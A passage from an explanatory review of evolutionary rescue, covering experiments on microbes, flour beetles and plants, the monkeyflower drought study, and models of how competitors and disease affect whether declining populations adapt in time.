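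Sex also increased survival in *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga. Bell describes an experiment in which the salt concentration rose over time. The few populations that survived the highest concentration had all started from several clones and reproduced sexually. In another experiment, researchers kept the algae in the dark, where only cells that can live on acetate survive. Long-term asexual lines nearly always died out, while most populations descended from outcrossed sexual ancestors survived. But sex can also break up good combinations of genes. In a later salt experiment that Uecker and colleagues discuss, algae that always reproduced sexually did best at intermediate speeds of change, but algae that did so only occasionally did better at the fastest speed.

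Larger populations also seem to acquire better mutations. Bell describes an experiment he ran with Samani in which yeast populations descended from single clones grew in vessels of different sizes at increasing salt concentrations. Larger populations later grew faster in salt that almost stopped the growth of their ancestor. All the useful variation must have come from new mutations, and larger populations had more of these, so their best mutation was better.

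Experiments with mutators, strains that mutate unusually fast, test the effect of mutation rate on survival more directly. In one experiment that Bell cites, the antibiotic cefotaxime always killed an ordinary strain of *E. coli* at concentrations that two mutator strains could survive. An earlier comparison in two species of bacteria was less informative, because almost every line survived whether or not it was a mutator.

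In 2023, Gifford and colleagues varied the initial share of mutators in *E. coli* populations and exposed them to one or two antibiotics. Mutators made resistance to both drugs more likely, even when only one drug was present. A model with carefully estimated parameters reproduced the results quantitatively, which Uecker and colleagues consider rare in this field. The model needed only mutations in the genes that the drugs target, although the bacteria had also changed in other ways.

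### Mutations that only slow change makes useful

Dallinger reported one of the earliest experiments on evolution in 1887, in which protists survived warming only if the temperature rose slowly enough. The obvious reason is that a slower decline leaves more time for a rescue mutation to arise, as in Marrec and Bitbol's model.

Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues found a second reason in 2013. They exposed 1,255 populations of *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin and raised the dose suddenly, moderately or gradually. Bell reports that very few populations survived the sudden increase, most survived the gradual one, and survival under the moderate one was in between. The survivors of the sudden increase had a single mutation in a gene for RNA polymerase, an enzyme that cells need to read their DNA. After a gradual increase, resistant bacteria usually had two or more mutations.

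The researchers engineered each mutation into bacteria separately to find out what it did. As the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) explains, some mutations helped only at low doses and could not save a population from the highest ones. But they made it possible for a later mutation to provide strong resistance.

A made-up example shows why the speed at which a dose rises matters so much. Suppose a population has 100 million cells, and mutations A and B each arise in one cell in 10 million. Mutation A protects against a low dose, and A and B together protect against a high one. If the high dose arrives at once, only a cell that already has both mutations can survive. If the mutations arise independently, one cell in 100 trillion has both, so the chance that the population contains such a cell is about one in a million.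 If a low dose comes first, the ten or so cells with A survive and multiply. Once their descendants have refilled the culture, about ten cells in each generation also gain B, and these can survive the high dose.

Lindsey's team also rebuilt the double mutants and their intermediate forms. The effect of one mutation depended strongly on whether the other was present, an interaction that geneticists call epistasis. According to Bell, the most resistant type could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones. Rapid change prevented this because the bacteria needed time at low doses to evolve the first of these types.

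This is stronger evidence than a difference in survival alone, because it identifies the steps and explains why they fail under a sudden dose. How often this explanation applies depends on the drug. A single mutation appears to give *Pseudomonas* full resistance to streptomycin. In such cases, a slow increase in dose gives a population more time to adapt but does not add new ways to become resistant. Even traces of a drug can matter when resistance builds up in steps, and Kerr suggested that low concentrations of antibiotics in industrial and farm run-off might prepare bacteria to resist high doses.

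Slower environmental change can also hinder adaptation from standing variation, as Guzella and colleagues found in a 2018 experiment with nematode worms. Some of the original worms already had genotypes suited to severe stress, but the population lost those genotypes during prolonged mild stress. Microbial experiments that start from a single clone cannot detect this effect, because the starting population has no such variation to lose. Their usual result, that populations fare better under slower change, is therefore less certain for species that depend on existing genetic diversity.

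### Movement between cultures

In 2011, Bell and Gonzalez reported an experiment on linked yeast cultures. According to McGill University's *Evolution to the rescue* (2011), they followed more than 2,000 populations with a robot that ran around the clock for several months. Each plate had a gradient of salt, so a population could spread into saltier wells only by adapting. Conditions worsened at one of three speeds. The populations stayed isolated on some plates, while on others cells moved either to neighbouring wells or across the whole plate. At the end, Bell and Gonzalez exposed the populations to a further, abrupt rise in salt.

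Populations were rescued most often when the environment deteriorated slowly and individuals could move locally, and adaptation took 50 to 100 generations. At the edge of the yeast's range, rescue was about twice as frequent with movement as without it, although according to Bell only 5 per cent of a population moved per growth cycle. Small populations at the edge adapted surprisingly often.

Local movement probably helped because tolerance develops in steps. A cell that can grow in one well may barely survive in the next, slightly saltier one, where its descendants can acquire another mutation, but it would die at the far end of the plate. One theoretical model predicts instead that movement over the whole area should be better. Uecker and colleagues point out that this model has only two environments and two genetic types, so it cannot represent step-by-step adaptation. It also lets migrants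 travel in both directions, while the yeast moved only up the gradient. For stress that varies by degrees, the experiment seems to be a better guide than the model.

Accounts differ on whether movement between populations helped yeast survive the final shock. McGill University reports that yeast connected to a population previously exposed to salt had a much better chance of surviving. Bell later wrote that earlier deterioration helped but movement had little effect. The effect of movement may have depended on the plate's history, since Uecker and colleagues describe a pronounced benefit where lethal conditions arrived abruptly after a long stable period.

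Immigrants can help a population survive a stress even if they have never been exposed to it. Bell describes work by Perron and colleagues in which some populations of bacteria exposed to rifampicin received immigrants from a drug-free population. Populations without immigrants often died out. Those that received at least as many immigrant cells as the experimenters carried over between growth cycles always survived, however fast the dose rose. Most large cultures contain a few rifampicin-resistant mutants, so each batch of immigrants was another chance to receive one.

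Too much immigration can prevent adaptation. Viruses that infect bacteria failed to adapt to a new host when there was heavy immigration from the old one. The linked-culture experiments varied the pattern of movement but not its rate, so they cannot show the rate at which movement becomes harmful.

Low-Décarie and colleagues extended the method in 2015 to whole communities of soil microbes on plates with different concentrations of dalapon, a herbicide. Communities recovered more often from a lethal dose if they were more diverse, had been exposed to milder doses before or could exchange members. This is weaker evidence of evolutionary rescue than the single-species experiments, because a community can also recover when resistant species replace sensitive ones, and the make-up of these communities did change. However, Bell notes that severe stress at first wiped out every species, and that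 adaptation therefore played a part.

### Does earlier stress help?

Lindsey's results suggest that mild stress should prepare a population for severe stress of the same kind. Gonzalez and Bell (2013) tested this in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change depends upon the history* with hundreds of populations of baker's yeast and *S. paradoxus*. They kept the populations at various tolerable salt concentrations for about 100 generations, then moved them to 150 grams per litre, which killed the ancestral strains of both species.

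Baker's yeast was more likely to survive if it had previously lived in saltier conditions, while *S. paradoxus* was less likely to. Gonzalez and Bell had expected earlier stress to have conflicting effects, because mutations that help in moderate salt may also help in lethal salt, but stress reduces a population, and a smaller population produces fewer mutations. A species that already tolerates salt well stays more numerous and needs to adapt less.

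Bell tentatively attributes the difference to the much greater initial salt tolerance of baker's yeast. The explanation is reasonable, but the two species differ in many other ways, so a proper test would need many strains with a range of tolerances.

Among the survivors, fitness in lethal salt was highest in large populations from salt concentrations below 20 grams per litre and in small populations that had adapted to more than 80. Populations from intermediate concentrations were less fit. Moderate past stress may therefore be the worst preparation, because it shrinks a population without selecting strongly for tolerance.

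Adapting to one stress can also leave a population more vulnerable to another. In 2017, Lachapelle and colleagues found that *Chlamydomonas* populations that had survived one hostile environment were more likely to die out in a different one than populations from good conditions. Differences in starting size did not explain this. Populations with the same history had very similar extinction rates, which suggests that earlier adaptation had changed them in consistent ways.

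Bell reports that yeast populations that had adapted to starvation were more likely than others to die immediately after meeting a new stress, but those that survived the first shock were more likely to recover in later generations. Their plastic response had become worse, but their capacity to evolve had improved.

Breaks from stress can be harmful too. Hao and colleagues exposed viruses to gradually rising temperatures and sometimes returned them to their original conditions. Fewer populations survived with these breaks than under uninterrupted warming. A break lets numbers recover, but it also stops selection for heat tolerance and may favour the original type again.

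### Dilution, acclimation and scale

The main strength of these experiments is that researchers can repeat a decline hundreds of times and change one factor at a time. They can also include populations that have little chance to adapt, such as genetically uniform parent strains. However, Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment that tests the central prediction that a higher maximum growth rate in the new environment makes rescue more likely.

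In many of the experiments, the stress can wipe out a population only in combination with dilution. Researchers keep microbes growing by regularly moving a small sample into fresh medium and discarding the rest. If each transfer keeps only one per cent of the cells, even a culture that grows fiftyfold between transfers halves every time. In the hybrid yeast experiment, cells had to double about every 11 hours to maintain their numbers. A strain that doubled every 12 hours would have shrunk by about a third with each transfer and eventually died out.

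Such declines are still real: absolute fitness over a full cycle of growth and dilution is below 1 because dilution removes more cells than growth replaces, just as boats can take more fish than a stock replaces. But the researcher chooses the dilution factor, so whether a salt concentration is lethal depends partly on the procedure. A concentration that wipes out yeast under hundredfold dilution might be survivable under tenfold dilution.

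Dilution also removes rare mutants at random. If a culture has 20 resistant cells and each transfer keeps one per cent of the culture, the chance that at least one resistant cell survives a transfer is about 18 per cent. Martin's and Gifford's models include these repeated losses, but most rescue models leave them out. The *Pseudomonas* experiments avoided the problem because the streptomycin killed the bacteria in a single vessel, without transfers.

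Survival can also depend on whether cells first spend time in mild stress. Bell describes *Chlamydomonas* lines that had evolved in salt and tolerated up to 20 grams per litre when moved there directly, while their ancestors failed at much lower concentrations. After a period in mild salt, the ancestors could also live at 20 grams per litre, and the evolved lines could live at about 40. Plasticity could therefore give the ancestors much of the tolerance that had looked like an evolutionary gain in the direct test. The evolved lines did have an inherited advantage, since some of it persisted when the researchers crossed them with the ancestor.

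Unlike salt or streptomycin, a living opponent can evolve in response when a population adapts. When Zhang and Buckling gradually warmed viruses that infect bacteria, the viruses lasted longer if the researchers prevented the bacteria from evolving. Otherwise, the viruses had to adapt to both the heat and a changing host. Experiments with a single fixed stress may therefore overestimate the chance of rescue for populations that also face an evolving opponent.

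Population size is the hardest limitation to get around. Gonzalez argued in 2011 that the same general processes operate in yeast and mammals, and that experiments on pandas or moose would take longer than the animals have left. But an endangered mammal species may have only a few hundred members, and in the *Pseudomonas* experiment even populations of at least 400 million cells died out 94 per cent of the time because they usually lacked one rare mutation.

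## Insects, plants and wild populations

Much of the experimental evidence on how small animal populations adapt comes from the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. It reproduces only sexually and carries two copies of most genes, as endangered mammals and birds do, but it completes a generation in about five weeks in a small box of flour.

### Genetic variation in flour beetles

Agashe (2009), in *The Stabilizing Effect of Intraspecific Genetic Variation on Population Dynamics*, used four strains of beetle that had lived on wheat flour for about 250 generations. On corn flour, a poor food for them, females laid 1 to 5 eggs a day, depending on the strain, compared with 8 to 20 on wheat. Agashe founded 45 populations on wheat, 45 on corn and 45 on adjacent patches of both. Each started with 120 beetles from one to four strains, and the experiment ran for about eight generations.

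On corn, 16 of the 18 single-strain populations died out (accidents had removed two others), compared with 4 of the 20 populations with two or three strains and none of the five with four strains. The last result is only weak evidence that four strains are better than two or three, because all five populations would have survived about a third of the time even if they had faced the same 20 per cent risk. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between one strain and several.

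The strains had different weaknesses on corn. Females of one strain laid the most eggs, but only 54 per cent of the eggs survived to adulthood. In another strain 86 per cent survived, but females laid about a quarter as many. Offspring of a cross between the two might combine the first strain's high egg production with the second's high survival.

Survival alone does not prove that adaptation rescued the beetles. The populations that survived on corn had also declined rapidly, and genetically diverse populations tended to persist better on wheat too, where they had nothing new to adapt to. *Effects of founding genetic variation on adaptation to a novel resource* (Agashe, Falk and Bolnick, 2011) provides evidence of adaptation. Within two years, the survivors on corn laid more eggs, more of those eggs survived, and the larvae developed faster. The beetles also ate more of each other's eggs.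 The diverse populations recovered sooner, although diversity sped up improvement in only one of these traits, the number of eggs laid.

### Adding beetles or adding genes

Conservation managers can add animals to a declining population, either to raise its numbers or to bring in new genes. Ruth Hufbauer, Brett Melbourne and colleagues compared both approaches with adaptation from a population's own variation. They followed 244 beetle populations, founded with 50 or 150 individuals, for six generations, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Rescuing species from extinction* (2015). Marshall reports in *CU research IDs new strategy to fight species extinction* that after a switch from wheat to corn, some populations received 11 to 33 genetically similar beetles, some received one to three from a different lineage, some received both, and some received neither.

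In a beetle experiment, about half of the populations left alone died out, while some of the others adapted and rebounded without help. Adding either a few dozen similar beetles or one to three with new genes reduced extinction, and the two effects were additive. But the beetles with new genes increased long-term growth far more. Colorado State University's *Using beetles to learn how to save endangered species* reports that both small and large populations grew rapidly within two generations of receiving them.

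Hufbauer's team thought that the new genes helped the beetles adapt to corn and masked the harm from inbreeding. In the Florida panther, a case Marshall cites, relief from inbreeding seems more important than adaptation. The panthers were heavily inbred in the mid-1990s, when managers brought in eight females from Texas, and by 2003 the population had tripled.

A later experiment suggests that immigrants matter much less when a population is already diverse. Durkee, Olazcuaga and colleagues (2024), in *Immigration delays but does not prevent adaptation following environmental change*, put 75 populations of 50 beetles each, from a genetically mixed stock, into flour containing an insecticide. The dose should have cut growth to about 0.4 offspring per beetle, enough to wipe out a population within ten generations if it did not adapt. Each population received zero, one or five immigrants per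 generation from an unexposed source.

After seven generations, 20 to 24 per cent of the populations in each group had died out. With only about 25 populations per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that immigrants helped. Populations without immigrants reached a higher growth rate one generation sooner, presumably because immigrants kept bringing susceptible genes back into the other groups. Durkee and colleagues then bred all the surviving populations for one generation in clean flour and tested their offspring at the same density with and without insecticide. They found that all three groups had adapted.

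Increasing a population's size can even reduce its fitness. Lewis, Pointer and colleagues (2024), in *Tests of evolutionary and genetic rescue using flour beetles, Tribolium castaneum*, worked with beetle lines that had evolved at 38°C in populations of 100. When the team rapidly enlarged some of these populations, fitness fell whether or not they also introduced migrants. Hybrid offspring of the migrants generally lived longer in the heat, but the team found no sign of rescue at the population level.

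### Populations prevented from adapting

None of these experiments directly measured how many populations would have survived without evolution. Stewart, Morris and colleagues (2017) did so in *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load* by stopping some populations from adapting. Each generation, they counted the beetles in these control populations and replaced them one for one with beetles from a large population on wheat, so numbers could still rise and fall as usual. The replacements had spent one generation on corn so that their mothers' diet would not distort the comparison.

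The table shows how many populations died out within eight generations on a very poor corn diet. The last column is based on the assumption that evolution never caused the extinction of a population that would otherwise have survived.

| Founding beetles | Died out, adaptation prevented | Died out, adaptation allowed | Doomed populations that evolution saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 67% | 28% |
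| 40 | 59% | 37% | 37% |

This is unusually direct evidence that evolution can save very small animal populations, but two-thirds of the smallest populations died out even though they could adapt. A milder corn diet protected the beetles more effectively than evolution did. Only one population on that diet died out, and it was a control.

The evolving populations outgrew the controls for about four generations, then declined, and by about the seventh generation they had lost their advantage. Stewart and colleagues suspected that inbreeding and drift had made harmful mutations common. If so, separate populations should have accumulated different mutations, and crossing them should mask many of these. The team mixed the surviving populations, and growth recovered. On the poor diet, the mixed populations grew while the controls were still shrinking, so the beetles had adapted to corn. The harm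 from drift was about as large as the gain from adaptation and had almost completely hidden it.

The same harm casts doubt on the assumption behind the table's last column. Among populations founded with ten beetles, those that could evolve but still died out did so about 1.2 times as fast as the controls. Restocking prevented the controls from adapting, but it also protected them from inbreeding. The table therefore shows the net effect of evolution, including the harm from inbreeding, and adaptation alone probably saved more populations than the table suggests.

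### Killifish in polluted water

Outside the laboratory, nobody can restock a control population every generation, and the evidence is less direct. In the 2024 preprint *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, Anstett, Anstett and colleagues count killifish, herbicide-resistant weeds, and Tasmanian devils that resist a contagious cancer among the best earlier cases.

Killifish are small fish of coastal marshes and estuaries, and some populations live in water polluted enough to kill others. In 2019 Oziolor and colleagues attributed one such population's survival to adaptive introgression, meaning that it had acquired helpful alleles by crossing with another species. This is strong evidence of adaptation to a deadly environment but only a partial case of rescue, because the link between the spread of these alleles and population size is indirect. Anstett and colleagues question how well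 a single, extremely strong poison represents climate change, which alters many conditions at once and often reverses for a few years.

### Scarlet monkeyflower in the California drought

Scarlet monkeyflower is a perennial that grows beside streams from southern Oregon to northern Baja California. Amy Angert's team began monitoring it in 2010, two years before California entered its most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years.

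The team surveyed 19 populations every year until 2018 and used survival, growth, reproduction and the number of new plants to calculate how fast each population was growing or shrinking. They also sequenced 347 plants collected from 55 populations shortly before the drought and found 605 places in the genome where one variant was more common in certain climates. Finally, they sequenced 401 plants collected from 11 populations between 2010 and 2016 and tracked 374 of these variants through the drought.

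The first of the three tests of rescue is a decline caused by drought, and the evidence for this is good. Fifteen of the 19 populations declined, and those whose winters were driest relative to their usual climate declined most.

Evidence of adaptation is more mixed. If drought selected for variants typical of hot, dry places, these should have become more common. Variants can also spread by chance in small, shrinking populations, a process called genetic drift, so the team compared the climate-linked variants with randomly chosen ones. The dry-climate variants spread more than drift could explain in only three of the 11 populations. They tended to become rarer in four of the seven central and northern populations. Plants usually escape drought by growing fast and flowering early. Anstett and colleagues suggest that dry-climate variants may help them do this, while northern conditions may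 favour plants that tolerate drought.

After the drought, 14 of the 19 populations were growing on average, and three had disappeared from the monitored sites. The preprint compares several possible predictors of how fast the populations grew.

| Predictor of growth after the drought | Variation explained | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of dry-climate variants during the drought | 46% | 0.019 |
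| Diversity at climate-linked sites before the drought | 12% | 0.093 |
| The same, without three outliers | 82% | below 0.0001 |
| Diversity across the whole genome | below 1% | 0.80 |

The first row is the central result, but it rests on only ten populations, the only ones with both kinds of data. With ten points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of this strength runs from below 0.2 to above 0.9, so the true relationship could be very weak or very strong. The third row calls for even more caution, because the relationship is weak until three of the 16 populations are left out for producing exceptionally many new plants, and producing new plants is a large part of recovering.

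Weather does not easily explain why some populations recovered better than others. If they recovered simply because the drought ended, those with wetter and cooler weather afterwards should have grown fastest, but the team found no such pattern across the 19 populations. This result does not show whether any population would have recovered if the drought had continued, or whether those that evolved would have died out if they had not. The role of evolution is also harder to judge because the team measured recovery after the worst of the drought, when variants that help in dry conditions should have mattered less.

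Another possibility is that crowding eased, leaving the most room for regrowth in the populations that had lost the most plants. But Anstett and colleagues found no correlation between growth rates before and after the drought. They also argue that reduced crowding would not explain why growth was related to genetic change at climate-linked sites in particular. The second argument is stronger, though it depends on the same ten populations.

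The final paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026 under a new title, *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*. The detailed statistics above come from the preprint, but the published abstract and the journal's summary give the same numbers of populations, 55 sequenced and 19 monitored. The published abstract weakens the preprint's claim that the findings "demonstrate evolutionary rescue in the wild" to say that they demonstrate "the possibility of evolutionary rescue", which fits the evidence better.

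UBC's press release, *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026), made the bolder claim that researchers had shown "for the first time in the wild" that plant populations can evolve fast enough to rebound from extreme drought. That may be right for plants and drought, but the study does not completely prove rescue in nature because it lacks a comparison with populations that could not evolve. The release also gives useful evidence that descendants of the fastest-evolving populations lost less water through their leaves during photosynthesis. The monkeyflower study is still more complete than the earlier cases, since it followed population size and genetic change in the same places before, during and after the crisis.

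### Populations that adapted and died out anyway

Outdoor experiments allow more replication than a natural drought. In the GrENE-net project, researchers sowed the same mixture of thale cress lines in about 30 gardens across Europe, the Middle East and North America and followed the populations for up to five years. Populations in similar climates tended to evolve in the same direction. In warm climates, populations that changed predictably tended to survive, while erratic genetic change was an early warning of extinction. In theory, this pattern is expected if selection controls which variants spread in a healthy population and chance takes over as the population collapses. Because every garden began with the same mixture, poorer starting stock is unlikely to explain the extinctions.

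Strong selection can leave few survivors. *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* (Heinen, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial of 517 thale cress lines from two regions with different climates. In hot, dry conditions, only lines from the warmer, drier region survived and reproduced. Selection this strong also removes much of the variation a population might need to survive the next crisis.

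A population may also adapt in one trait but not in another. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* describes wild butterflies that took up a new food plant in forest clearings in the 1980s. They were badly suited to it in several ways and quickly adapted in at least one. Another trait apparently failed to adapt, conditions changed, and the population on the new plant died out. A biologist who had measured only the first trait might have predicted that the population would survive.

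### A forecast for a mountain plant

Early snowmelt threatens scarlet gilia, the Colorado plant whose leaf thickness evolved in a model described earlier. In that model, the expected population fell from 200 to about 20 and then recovered, but 4 of 10 simulated populations died out.

That forecast is optimistic because it assumes that selection is always as strong as in the most extreme of the 12 years studied. With average selection, about 90 per cent of the simulated populations died out. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* also models a more realistic gradual change, in which the snow melts 0.2 days earlier each year. A population of hybrids between scarlet gilia and a close relative would then fall below two plants in 2128 without evolution in this one trait, and in 2138 with it.

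Plasticity makes a much larger difference. Individual plants already grow thicker leaves in years of early snowmelt. When the model includes this response as well as evolution, the hybrid population never falls below ten plants and starts growing again in 2202. When the model also includes random variation in snowmelt, births and deaths, the population has about a 60 per cent chance of rescue. A second population, of ordinary scarlet gilia, is growing now, but the model predicts that it will start to decline by 2045 and die out even with plasticity.

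These dates are rough because the model covers only one trait, though others may also evolve, and assumes that plants can keep thickening their leaves at the same rate without any drawback. Still, comparing evolution alone with evolution plus plasticity suggests that evolution in a single trait may often be too slow by itself.

### Large animals and trees

Scarlet gilia has a generation time of about five years, and many trees and large mammals have far longer ones. Long generations are a serious handicap when the environment keeps changing, because more change accumulates before each new generation can respond. If the climate shifts the best value of a trait by 0.01 standard deviations a year, the shift is about 0.05 standard deviations per generation for scarlet gilia and more for longer-lived species.

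| Organism | Generation time | Shift per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Flour beetle | 5 weeks | 0.001 |
| Scarlet gilia | 5 years | 0.05 |
| A slow-growing tree | 40 years | 0.4 |

Pagel and colleagues estimated a long-term limit of 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation. The beetle's rate is well below this limit, gilia's is slightly above it, and the tree's is at least ten times the limit.

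After a single abrupt change, a longer generation need not reduce the chance of rescue if it slows decline and adaptation equally. But drought, logging and hunting can kill adults at a rate that depends little on how fast they breed. At a net loss of 10 per cent a year, a flour beetle population shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation, while a population of trees with a 40-year generation shrinks by more than 98 per cent before selection has had a full generation to act. Long life does offer some protection, since mature trees can survive a short drought that would kill seedlings, but this is not evolutionary rescue because they survive without adapting.

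Large animals also tend to have small populations. If 500 animals decline by 5 per cent per generation, and each copy of a gene has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring a rescue mutation, Orr and Unckless's formula gives an average of 0.02 mutants before the population dies out. If each mutant had a 10 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, the chance of rescue would be about 0.2 per cent. Chevin and Bridle note that even in microbes, new mutations can save a population only within a fairly narrow range of stress. The population survives milder stress without them and dies out under harsher stress regardless.

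Low fertility is a further obstacle. A plant that produces thousands of seeds can replace itself even if selection kills nearly all of them, but a mammal that raises a few young in its lifetime can't survive losses on that scale as a population. Selection strong enough to change such a population quickly may therefore also wipe it out. If a few well-adapted animals survive, their numbers grow slowly, which leaves them exposed to accidents and inbreeding for longer.

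Heinen and colleagues doubt that surviving an extreme event usually prepares a population for the next one, because heatwaves and floods come unpredictably and leave fewer, less diverse survivors. The monkeyflower team thinks the drought may have left some of its plant populations better prepared, or may have used up variation that they will need. Angert contrasts monkeyflowers with Douglas fir and red cedar, and the arithmetic above supports her doubts about the trees.

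### Why biologists miss rescues

Rescue may be more common in short-lived species than the few documented cases suggest. An insect with ten generations a year could crash, adapt and recover within 20 generations, or two years. A survey done every five years would have only a 40 per cent chance of falling within that period. Even if it did, a single low count would look like a bad season, because numbers would be back to normal by the next survey.

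The genetic evidence is just as easy to lose. Proving that an allele spread during a decline requires samples from before and during it, and few people sample a common species that seems to be doing well. The monkeyflower team had stored leaves and seeds before anyone knew a severe drought was coming. Failed rescues can also go unrecorded, because a population that dies out between surveys leaves nothing to sequence. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often rescue succeeds.

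Stewart's beetle experiment shows that even frequent population counts can mislead. Only the controls and the final mixing revealed how much the beetles had evolved. On the milder corn diet, the evolving populations grew and then shrank, a pattern easily mistaken for the effect of ordinary crowding. On the poor diet, their numbers rose only slightly, which looked like a failure to adapt.

Evolutionary rescue is easier to study in pests because people count them closely and repeatedly try to kill them. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* describes examples of evolutionary rescue in conservation as rare and cites rats and rabbits that adapted to human attempts to control them as the best-documented cases outside laboratory experiments.

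## Rescue from competitors, diseases and deliberate extermination

As a population adapts, a competing species, a disease or a farmer's choice of pesticide can change in response, which may make the threat stronger or weaker while the population is still recovering.

### How a rival lowers the chance of rescue

A population that shares its food with a competitor is usually smaller than it would be alone, so it carries less variation and produces fewer mutations. Bell imagines two similar species that together are as numerous as a single species would be. Under severe stress, the pair is as likely as the single species to contain or produce a resistant type. But that type may appear in only one of the two, in which case the other dies out.

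In the earlier example from Orr and Unckless, a population of a million had an 86 per cent chance of rescue by new mutation. A species with half a million members has a 63 per cent chance. With two such species, at least one survives 86 per cent of the time, but both survive only 40 per cent of the time.

Those odds overestimate the chance of rescue for whichever species adapts second, because they treat the two declines as independent. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* simulated pairs of species that help each other grow but compete for resources when numbers are high. Once one species produced adapted mutants and began to refill the habitat, its partner declined faster and had less time to produce adapted mutants of its own. The review *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a disturbed world* describes the same pattern in several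 models of competing species, where some species survive by adapting and many others die out because competition has increased.

Competition can also slow adaptation directly. *Biotic interactions govern genetic adaptation to toxicants* reports experiments in which populations evolved resistance to a pesticide more slowly when they competed with another species. Predators slowed both the evolution of resistance and its loss after the pesticide was gone.

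### When a rival speeds adaptation

A competitor also affects which traits do best, and this can help. Osmond and de Mazancourt (2015), in *How Competition Affects Evolutionary Rescue*, worked out when the help outweighs the harm. Let k be the number of individuals that the habitat could support, given the population's current trait, and let C be the number by which the competitor reduces this, leaving k − C. Adaptation is faster with the competitor than without it if

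|slope of (k − C)| > |slope of k| × k/(k − C)

where a slope is the change in a quantity for each unit of change in the trait.

Suppose the habitat could support 1,000 individuals, and each unit of change in a trait towards the new optimum adds 100. A competitor that reduces the population by 200 also cuts the supply of mutations by a fifth. To make up for this, each unit of change must reduce the competitor's effect by more than 25 individuals. If the competitor reduces the population by 500, each unit must reduce its effect by more than 100. A competitor is therefore most likely to help if it is weak and the population can quickly escape competition from it, perhaps by switching to a food the competitor cannot eat. If the competitor already uses the new food, it slows adaptation and can even push the trait away from the new optimum.

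Faster adaptation does not guarantee rescue, because the competitor keeps numbers down throughout. If even a perfectly adapted population would be smaller than Nc, no speed of adaptation is enough. Osmond and de Mazancourt could calculate how long a population without competitors stays below Nc, but not how long one with competitors does. Their model also assumes that numbers always match what the habitat can support, which fits finches whose seed supply has shrunk better than it fits a population in rapid decline.

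If the optimum keeps moving, competition between two species can help one and harm the other. According to *A theoretical quantitative genetic study of negative ecological interactions and extinction times*, competition first pushes the two species' traits apart, leaving one further behind when the optimum starts to move. That species always dies out sooner than it would alone, because competition keeps pushing its traits away from the optimum. The other often lasts longer, because competition pushes its traits in the direction the optimum is moving. This benefit is modest but appears under a wide range of conditions.

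Evolution can also allow both competitors to persist. In *Evolutionary rescue can maintain an oscillating community undergoing environmental change* (2013), Fussmann and Gonzalez modeled two species that eat the same living food and coexist only because the numbers of all three keep rising and falling. Gradual environmental change could let one competitor eliminate the other. When the species could evolve fast enough, all three persisted, although the length and height of their cycles changed.

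Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors can help a population adapt. *Performance in a novel environment subject to ghost competition* describes an earlier experiment in which spider mites adapted better to a new environment when a related species was present. This happened when many immigrants were arriving from a poorly adapted population. Competition may have removed the immigrants' unhelpful genes faster than the new environment alone could have.

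### A losing species that came back

In the 1960s, David Pimentel and colleagues tested whether a species losing to a competitor can evolve fast enough to reverse the outcome. *Selection, Spatial Distribution and the Coexistence of Competing Fly Species* (1965) describes houseflies and blowflies that competed for the same food in 16 connected cages. The houseflies did better at first, and the blowflies became rare. After about a year, the blowflies increased rapidly and the houseflies died out. Blowflies taken from the cages before the reversal also beat houseflies in separate contests, so they had become better competitors.

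Pimentel's explanation was that selection acts differently on rare and common species. If 95 per cent of the flies are houseflies, blowfly larvae compete mostly with houseflies, so selection favours blowflies that do well against them. Housefly larvae compete mostly with each other, so selection does little to make them better at competing with blowflies.

Rarity also has a disadvantage, since a rare species has less variation for selection to act on. The connected cages probably mattered because they slowed the houseflies' advance and gave the blowflies more time to adapt. In later work with fruit flies, a weak strain did not improve after living with a stronger one that it could not breed with. It became a worse competitor than flies of the same strain that had lived alone, possibly because of inbreeding.

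In a much longer experiment, Zhou, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Dispersal Enhances Abiotic Adaptation in Populations Under Interspecific Competition Compared to Isolation*, grew the bacteria *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas fluorescens* together for about 2,400 generations. At 31°C, where *E. coli* is the stronger competitor, *Pseudomonas* died out in four of the six isolated cultures. *E. coli* was the weaker competitor at 19°C, where it survived but made up only about 9 per cent of the cells on average and never became dominant.

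No species died out in cultures that regularly received cells from cultures at other temperatures. That is weak evidence of evolutionary rescue, because the cooler cultures kept supplying *Pseudomonas* to the warm ones. The isolated cultures are more comparable to Pimentel's flies, and they suggest that reversals are uncommon. But adaptation may have been harder for the bacteria, because each species started as a single asexual strain and depended on new mutations, while the flies could reshuffle variation they already had.

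### Why it helps if a disease spares some hosts

A disease infects only some of its hosts at any time, whereas a poison in the water reaches every fish at once. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, asked whether this partial exposure makes rescue more or less likely. Hosts that escape infection keep breeding, which supports the population. But if many unadapted hosts escape, a protective allele has less of an advantage and spreads more slowly.

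A made-up example shows how the two effects compare. In a population of 1,000 hosts, 10 carry a protective allele and have an absolute fitness of 1.1 whether or not they are exposed to the disease. The others also have a fitness of 1.1 if they are not exposed, but 0.5 if they are.

| | All hosts exposed | Half of hosts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of ordinary hosts | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Generations until carriers are the majority | 6 | 15 |
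| Lowest population size | 25 | 73 |
| Ordinary hosts that live during the decline | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Selection is much slower when half the hosts escape, but the population stays almost three times as large at its lowest point. Carriers multiply by 1.1 per generation either way, so sparing the other hosts does not slow their growth in this example. If the population had no carriers at the start, the slower decline would also give it about two and a half times as many chances to produce a carrier.

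Too much protection stops adaptation. If fewer than a sixth of the hosts are exposed, ordinary hosts can replace themselves, so the population stops declining but depends on continued protection. If the allele also reduces fertility, as many defences do, selection can start to remove it.

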